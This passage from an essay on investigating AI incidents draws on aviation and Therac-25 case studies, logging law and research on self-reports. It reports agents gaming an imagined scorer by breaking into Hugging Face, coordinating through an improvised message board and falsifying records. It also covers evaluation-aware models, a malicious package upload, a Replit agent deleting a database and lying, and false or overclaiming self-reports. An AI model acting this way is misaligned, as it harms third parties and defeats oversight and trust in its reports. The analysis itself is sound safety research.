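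A failure's rarity in service is a poor guide to how hard it is to investigate, because a failure can be rare across all traffic and still common for a particular input. The confusingly worded ticket described earlier leads to a misreading in 60 percent of runs. If only one ticket in a million had that wording, the company would see the failure very rarely, but an investigator with the ticket could reproduce it on the first or second attempt.

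Failures that remain rare even with the exact input take the most effort to study. If the transcript contains an intermediate step that is reasonably common, the investigator can start there, as with the misreading. If the weights are available, a single pass over the recorded tokens recomputes their probabilities and shows which choices were unlikely. Neither method helps when the record contains only the outcome.

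Investigators can also avoid unnecessary runs by stopping where an estimate has become precise or stable and continuing where it is still uncertain. AISI (2026) has published an open-source tool, optstop, that does this. It saves runs on common failures but can't lower the minimum number needed for rare ones.

### When the model recognises a reconstruction

An investigator who rebuilds an incident hopes the model will behave as it did the first time. But models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and this may change what they do. Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that only notices that its surroundings look simulated and one that also infers what the test is meant to measure and adjusts its behaviour to suit. They consider the second case more dangerous for an investigation, because a model can't game a test without some idea of what it measures.

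In the Myanmar scenario, the model mentioned a test in fewer than 10 percent of the runs, and the rates of whistleblowing were nearly the same in runs with and without such remarks. The researchers still excluded the runs with these remarks, but this removes only the cases in which the model stated its suspicion.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

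It is also unclear what the improvement means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the later investigation of the GitHub attack, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Improvement from training would carry over to real use, but improvement from awareness of being evaluated might not.

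In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning calls the test a simulation. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model has a dangerous tendency, but the measured rate is not an estimate of how often that tendency leads to harm in deployment.

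The size of the problem depends on how much the investigator has to invent. The security exercises took place on the open internet, which nobody can copy, so a reconstruction has to include made-up GitHub pages and replies from strangers. For the support agent, a copy of the company's database returns the same customer record in the same format, so the model cannot distinguish the copy from the original until the deletion.

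## Whether the records of an AI incident are good enough

To resample the support agent's run, an investigator needs the transcript, a copy of the database and a model that still runs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The outside investigators had more than a thousand transcripts but could not run the model behind most of them. OpenAI had recorded most of what its agents did and let outsiders read the records, so the incident is a good test of how far records can make up for being unable to repeat a failure.

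### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a security test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model trained to keep working on hard tasks, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and without internet access, but agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board.

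Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without using the specified weakness. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject such flags, although OpenAI ran no such check. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scorer. They obtained private data and administrator access to some of its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, found evidence linking it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

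### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigate on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days there, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

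They did not have all of this at the start. During the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

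OpenAI then used a simple text search to collect almost 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that posted them. They traced six more to an agent or its script without finding the action, and could not trace the last one.

The larger set of records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some records, and only then could they put the agents' large joint projects in order. If they had stopped after two visits, their account would have covered less than a third of the relevant activity. They had offered to stop there and state the limitation, and OpenAI at first accepted because collecting the full records would take longer.

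Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only small parts of them. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, including twelve searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, and produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised a malicious code submission without making clear that its harmless-looking description was deceptive.

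GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying, but it couldn't rule out that they had and doubts it would have noticed. Using a model with published weights, run on OpenAI's own servers, would have removed this doubt without sending the transcripts to a competitor, though the model might have been worse at the analysis.

### What the records lacked

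A flight recorder stores measurements in order, timed against a known clock. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI told the investigators that recovering the time of every action would take too long and use too much computing. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example in the date in a web server's reply, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly.

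To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. These errors matter when investigators want to know which agent copied an idea from which. For instance, METR could not be sure whether some agents that seemed to have discovered a technique early had actually done so.

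METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. The rest is missing partly because the system sometimes reset an agent's virtual computer to an earlier state, which erased the end of its record, and partly because some transcripts end too early. A reset also removed the same period from the text the agent was working from, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending messages it had written. The estimate rests largely on the sample of 100 messages. By Wilson's formula, 93 traced actions out of 100 are compatible with a true share of 86 to 97 percent.

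Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case that METR found was small and easy to spot.

Agents could have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR considers this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and none of their earlier attempts to delete messages seems to have worked. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

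The largest gap was the model itself, which the investigators could not question or run. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just led a break-in, and it preserved the evidence, since the weights still exist. Aviation authorities also lock up wreckage, but they do so to let laboratories test it. OpenAI could similarly let investigators run the model on an isolated machine with invented targets.

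OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed on a scope that left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June–13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private version contained more than a hundred.

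METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. Accident investigators working under ICAO's rules don't have this concern because they don't need to be invited back.

### Which methods the records allowed

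The four ways of studying a past run, applied to this incident, come out as follows.

| Method | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Yes, for a little over 90 percent of the message-board activity | Yes, and for training runs as well |
| Recomputing probabilities from the recorded tokens | No, because they had no access to the weights | Only if it unlocks the weights |
| Resampling | Not for the research model, but possible in principle for GPT-5.6 Sol | Only if it unlocks the research model, though it can run new tests on others |
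| Exact replay | No | Not realistically |

Exact replay would have been impossible even if OpenAI had recorded every seed. Each agent's actions depended on when it read the other agents' messages, and the records don't contain the exact times. The agents were also working against Hugging Face's live systems, which the company has since repaired.

Resampling a single agent is more realistic. An investigator could give GPT-5.6 Sol the messages a recorded agent had read and start it from the moment that agent joined the attack. The investigators had 122 transcripts from Sol's runs and access to a version of Sol without security filters. But the methods METR lists are searches and classifications of the records. The investigators had no alternative to these methods for the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents.

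This limits what METR can claim about motives. It found from the agents' reasoning that most of them joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, and that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Playback can establish that the agents wrote these things, but not that their stated reasons led them to attack, and the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues are a reason to doubt that they did. To find out whether the imagined scorer caused the attack, someone would have to tell the agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked.

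Part of the failure, agents improvising a message board, recurred without anyone arranging it. After heavy agent traffic crashed the software store on 4 July, OpenAI replaced it with an empty one, which erased the messages on the board that agents had been using. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again, through a different feature of the new store, and that night one of them started the board that the attackers would use. OpenAI had seen improvised message boards during training since May. The records from before the attack therefore made it predictable that agents would build a board, but not that they would use it to break into Hugging Face.

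### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, 26 August, covers much more. Its timeline begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the store, and gives the time of most events to the minute. OpenAI also searched the training runs behind the research model and reviewed millions of recorded runs, neither of which the outside investigators could do. It applied the software that reviews agents' actions in its products to recorded runs from the incident, to see which actions the software would have flagged. It also built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym.

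The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on several details:

- OpenAI dates the first message on the main board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00. The difference is probably one of definition, since METR describes the founding agent making test entries seven hours before it posted a message meant for others.
- On the morning of 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left in public. OpenAI counts 14 of them, and METR counts two working ones.
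- OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use other logs, but an outsider has no means of checking.
- METR understood that replacing the store had erased the earlier messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old store's storage, so a copy may exist, but METR saw no messages from between 26 June and 6 July.

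None of these differences changes the overall story, but the differing credential counts show that two careful readings of the same records can lead to different factual findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

Readers can't settle the differences themselves either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents and included no code, whereas Hugging Face published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Without the exact prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can recreate the incident closely enough to test which part of the instructions mattered.

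### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's investigation began with an alert. Records can also reveal incidents that set off no alert, if someone has kept them and searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it disclosed that month. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

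The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others that were equally serious. That is encouraging but weak evidence that no other serious incidents remain. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

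METR has since gained closer access to Anthropic than it had to OpenAI, where it could only request datasets. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that from October METR researchers have the same access to internal systems as employees, for safety reviews. This should help with the problem of selected records, because investigators could run their own searches instead of depending on the company's choice of transcripts. Abdullahi notes that the arrangement also raises questions about the reviewers' independence.

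Access to the model matters as much as access to records. According to Kumari, the reviews of the Mythos 5 attack on a GitHub project appeared on 23 October, three months after the event. Anthropic and AISI could still run Mythos 5, so they could measure its attack rate. The Hugging Face investigators had more than ten times as many transcripts but couldn't measure the research model's attack rate.

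### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest equivalent to aviation's rules on evidence, but its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide for themselves which events are relevant, so a log without the chain of thought, the seed or the exact model version might comply.

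Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, so a company that deleted its records after six months could have lost the evidence before it knew there was anything to investigate.

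Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or that this is reasonably likely, so it doesn't have to reproduce the failure first. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if someone died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule resembles ICAO's duty to protect wreckage. Rewriting the prompt, a software team's usual first response, could break it.

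The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 73 is in a separate chapter but depends on the same classification, so in practice it is delayed too. A customer-support agent would not normally count as high-risk, so none of the four articles would require the company to keep the transcript of the deletion.

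Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, explains how a company can meet this duty. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. They must keep this documentation for at least five years.

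The Code covers much of what an investigator needs, but it is unclear how far it applies to the Hugging Face incident. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack. The rules apply more clearly to the small part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to keep a withdrawn model in working order, which was the most damaging gap in this case.

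### Privacy and storage

Companies have good reasons not to keep every record. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and people can often demand that it delete data about them. A support agent's transcripts contain customers' names, complaints and account details, so the company may have to delete a transcript if the customer asks, unless it needs the transcript to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

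Keeping everything can also break promises to users. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. OpenAI, which normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days, objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

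NASA deals with the conflict by removing identifying details from a report and destroying the original. That works less well for language models. If an analyst replaces a customer's name in the ticket with "Customer A", the model receives different tokens, and the recomputed probability of a misreading may change. Playback still works after this kind of editing, but recomputation and resampling need the original text. A company could keep the original encrypted, with the key held by someone outside the team that runs the agent, and give most readers the edited version.

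Records of tests and training runs usually contain little customer data, so the privacy argument for deleting them early is weaker. The Hugging Face transcripts are an exception because they show agents obtaining other people's private data and login credentials. Such records need tighter access controls, but deleting them would destroy the evidence of what the agents took.

Text takes little storage. A token takes up about four bytes, so a year of 40,000 support runs at 2,000 tokens each comes to about 320 megabytes. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident averaged five million tokens, they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Even the weights of a model with a trillion parameters need only about a terabyte at one byte each. Copies of the databases and virtual computers that agents work on can be far larger, and keeping an old model ready to run ties up expensive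 chips.

Reading the records costs more than storing them. METR and Redwood had free access worth about $300 per transcript, and they still lacked the time to read some of the results. A company can't examine every failure that closely, so it has to decide in advance which records to keep and for how long. The support company could delete ordinary transcripts after 30 days but keep any that involve a deletion, a refund or a complaint. It could also keep a short entry for every run for several years, listing the time, the model version, the sampling settings, the seed and the tools that the agent called. If a customer reported a missing record a year later, the entry would show that the agent had called the deletion tool and which model version it was using.

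## Whether a callback interview can still work

The log entry for the deletion wouldn't show what the ticket was meant to achieve or how anyone noticed the loss. NASA's analysts fill gaps like these by phoning the person who filed the report. After an AI failure, investigators could question the user or, in a sense, the model itself.

### What a pilot can tell an analyst

William Reynard, a director of ASRS, thought accident investigators were generally good at establishing what had happened but less good at establishing why, partly because the pilots have often died. Pilots survive incidents, and most will talk if the scheme protects them. Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that reporters admitted human errors in more than 70 percent of the reports NASA had received by the mid-1990s. They described what they had perceived and felt as well as what they had done,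 and some examined their own motives and misconceptions.

A callback draws out more of this. A pilot who descended too early might explain that the clearance sounded like the one he was expecting, or that the first officer had started to object. A flight data recorder captures neither. Analysts also code "recovery factors", the reasons the event was an incident and not an accident, so they need to know what nearly happened and what prevented it.

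Analysts may not check a reporter's account with anyone else. Reynard acknowledged that reporters have biases and fears, but he thought relying on their accounts was usually better than questioning bystanders or second-guessing the crew.

### What the user of an AI system can tell an analyst

The employee who wrote the support ticket could tell an analyst that everyone in the office says "clear out" when they mean archive, and that the loss was discovered only because the customer phoned. The analyst would learn what the employee wanted, what harm followed and what limited it, but the employee couldn't explain why the agent misread the ticket.

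Some failures are hard to recognise without the user's help. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT's macro deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. Someone reading only the code could not have known it was wrong.

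An early callback can also preserve evidence. The analyst can ask the user to keep the conversation and note the time, which helps identify the model version. The user may also have saved preferences that the product adds to every prompt without displaying them.

### The Therac-25 and the speed of typing

Sometimes the operator's actions trigger the failure, and an interview can then solve the case. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

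On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key to skip through the other entries. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescribed one, so she told it to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and the patient died five months later.

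Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but couldn't reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone. The patient had compared the sensation to an electric shock, and the engineers suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and this patient died within three weeks.

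The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced the message. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as experienced operators do, and Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. The next day an AECL engineer phoned to say that he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager told him that he had to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

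The software could finish reading the prescription before the operator finished editing it. One part of the machine then moved into position for electrons while other settings stayed set for X-rays, which require a much stronger beam. AECL had the machine and the software, but it didn't know how fast the operator typed.

The operator also mattered in Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger found the same bug in an older machine, the Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers could trip three times a week and then not for months. Borger noticed that this happened whenever a new class of students started using the machine. They edited entries in unusual ways, and he found that certain sequences of edits coincided with blown fuses. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

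Some AI failures that look random may have a trigger of this kind. A complete transcript contains everything the model received, so an analyst doesn't need the user to remember the wording of a request. The user may still know about events outside the transcript, such as a colleague changing the same customer's record while the agent worked. But while Hager could produce the malfunction whenever he wanted once he knew the trigger, the employee could remember every detail of the deletion and still be unable to make it happen again.

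### Questioning the model

The agent that performed the deletion has no memory of the run, so an analyst who wants to question it has to paste the transcript into a new session. The model then interprets the transcript as any other reader would. If the company has upgraded the model in the meantime, the analyst is questioning a different model from the one that failed.

The original model may have one advantage over other readers. Given the same text, the same weights produce nearly the same activations as during the run. The internal state that led to the misreading is therefore present again while the model writes its answer, and the model might be able to report on it. It still couldn't explain the random draw, and an investigator with the weights can calculate the probability of the misreading without asking it.

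People cannot reliably report their own reasons either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. A callback to a pilot is still valuable, largely because the pilot knows facts that no record contains, such as what he could see through the windscreen. The agent has no such facts to add to a complete transcript.

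### False accounts by agents

The Replit agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 wrongly told its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. People often say this after a serious mistake, so a model can easily generate the sentence, and it is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database.

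Sheahan describes a similar case in which ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work between messages. When the frustrated user asked for the result several hours later, ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it couldn't do the work.

Models vary greatly in how often they give false reports. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had read the fact that made an action forbidden and took the action anyway. Of the reports that followed these violations, 5 percent were false for Google's Gemma-4 and 7 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with 46 percent for Qwen3.8 and 71 percent for Muse. Across 1,081 violations, 70 percent of reports were false when a request for permission had followed the action, and 8 percent were false otherwise. An investigator would therefore need to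 know a model's record of false reports before giving its account any weight.

An accurate report may still leave out most of what happened. The agents studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentioned about one action in eleven when summarising a finished session. The further a session had departed from the agent's original plan, the more the summary drifted back towards that plan. Analysts are most likely to want an explanation when a run has gone off course, which is when the agent's summary is most likely to mislead them.

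Giving an agent its transcript does not guarantee an accurate account. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that claim to have done more than they did, even though their tool records are in their context and nobody has pressed them to lie. The paper cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 percent of the misaligned behaviour found.

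### Explanations after the model learns the truth

A callback to a model would usually come after the failure was known. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this situation with six frontier models that had to judge authors' ages from their writing. In 603 sessions, the researchers told the model the right answer and asked it to explain its reasoning.

One model gave especially self-critical explanations. It opened by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions, and in 68 it used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", far more often than any other model. Yet the researchers found that the bias affected this model's judgements more than any other model's. They conclude that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. An analyst would probably believe a pilot who described an error this frankly.

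Models also describe their general habits inaccurately. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about how they usually behave, ten times each, and compared the answers with what they did on everyday tasks. In 96 percent of answers, the models claimed to explicitly admit their errors when correcting them, but on average they did so in 23 percent of cases. They sometimes described their behavior as worse than it was. In 61 percent of answers, they reported making no visible check of their work after feedback, but they failed to make one in only 37 percent of cases.

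### Chains of thought and introspection

The chain of thought might be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it during the run. A chain of thought is faithful if it reveals what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Those models are from early 2025, but *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes models acknowledging the hints in only a minority of their reasoning.

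For the deletion, the analyst can rely on the chain of thought to show that the agent described the request as a removal, since that description is part of what happened. But the phrase "clear out" may have caused the misreading even if the reasoning never mentions it.

Other experiments test whether a model knows things about itself that an observer can't learn from its behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model did better even when the second was generally stronger, and it still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities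 no better than they matched those of other models.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added activations associated with a particular concept while a model was running, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, noticing about one time in five.

In his most relevant experiment for a callback, Lindsey made it appear that the model had answered a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also added the activations for "bread" to the part of the run before the word, the model tended to say it had meant the word and give a reason. The model apparently used its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant the word, which a reader of the transcript could not do, but the reason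 it gave was false.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds evidence that some reports depend on internal states. The researchers changed the model's activations while keeping the visible text the same, and its reports changed accordingly. So the same model may sometimes be able to report things about its run that another reader couldn't learn from the text. But the experiments used simple states that the researchers had planted, while a misread ticket could depend on thousands of small influences.

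### Training models to confess

Developers might be able to train models to answer investigators' questions more honestly. Self-report fine-tuning, a method by Li and colleagues, trains a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that models trained this way also admitted hidden goals that the training had not covered. The paper's own method puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the model works, so training it cannot affect how the model does its job. If the company has kept the model, investigators could in principle switch the adapter on and give it the transcript of an old run.

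Models also confess to things that aren't true. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models about traits that other models had been trained to have, such as making up citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four of these traits when answering 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so for 0 to 2.5 percent. A few of the admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do sometimes make up citations.

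*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a specific, alarming confession from a control model with no implanted trait. The question largely determined the details of the confession. An analyst who asks an agent whether it deleted the record to save storage space may therefore get a detailed confession to that motive, even if the agent had a different reason.

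False confessions matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an investigator questions a model about 1,000 runs, 50 of which involved deliberate rule-breaking. If the model confesses in 90 percent of those 50 and in 20 percent of the other 950, it produces 45 true confessions and 190 false ones. If it confessed falsely in only 2 percent of the 950, it would produce 19 false confessions, and most of its confessions would be true. An investigator therefore needs to know how often the model confesses falsely when asked similar questions before relying on a confession.

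A model's explanation can still suggest what to examine, and an investigator can test it by editing the input and resampling. The people who built and ran the system, such as the nine OpenAI researchers interviewed about the Hugging Face attack, can answer questions about settings and training better than the model can.

### Diagnosis from users' reactions

Sheahan's team at OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases into themes. This method doesn't require anyone to file a report or answer a phone.

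Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Worsening mood can therefore help narrow the search, but it doesn't prove a failure. If 2 percent of conversations without worsening mood contained a violation, about 4 percent of those with it would, and in the remaining 96 percent the mood would have worsened for some other reason. A judge asked to find a fault may also see one that isn't there.

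Sheahan's team therefore tested the judges on real conversations and conversations with human testers, in which problems were more common than in normal use. The judges rated each problem from 0 to 7, and the team compared these ratings with human experts' ratings. As a judge, GPT-5 matched the experts more closely than the older models o3 and o1, and was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The method also reproduced known differences between ChatGPT versions, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o.

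A judge reading the conversation can find failures that a callback scheme would miss because users never report them, including some that users apparently didn't notice. In the ChatGPT case about background work, the judge found the false progress reports by comparing the assistant's contradictory statements. But a judge can't ask what the user meant by an ambiguous request and has to infer it from what the user wrote. It also diagnoses only what the assistant did wrong in the conversation, not what in the model produced the error.

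The method works only if the user's reaction appears in the conversation. In the support agent's case, nobody was talking to the agent when it deleted the record. The first sign of trouble was a phone call from the customer, and the company would have to match that complaint to the right run before a judge model could use it.

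## Whether a root cause can be found in training data and weights

Once the company has matched the customer's complaint to the right run, it knows that the agent misread the ticket, but not what made a misreading likely enough to happen. To explain that, an investigator has to name a factor and show that it mattered. If the failure occurs in only some runs, this means removing the factor and comparing the failure rates with and without it.

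In the earlier example, replacing "clear out" with "archive" cut the misreadings from 8 to 2 in every 400 runs. At least 6 of those 8 misreadings would not have happened without the original phrase. In general, if the failure rate is p₁ with a factor and p₀ without it, the chance that a given failure depended on the factor is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

which is 75 percent here. Epidemiologists use the same fraction to judge whether an exposure caused a particular patient's illness.

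The calculation works equally well for a faulty program, a line in the instructions, a reward used in training or a set of training documents, as long as someone can remove that factor without changing the rest. An engineer can restore an old program in minutes, but removing a document from a model's training means training the model again.

### Faults in the software that serves the model

In early August 2025, people began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. The complaints at first looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), attributes the worse answers to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

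From 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually returned to the same server, so some people got poor answers for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

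The other two bugs appeared in late August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters that Karvonen and colleagues mention. The other was in the software that chooses tokens, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. The two are easy to confuse because both produced odd words on the same kind of chip in the same weeks.

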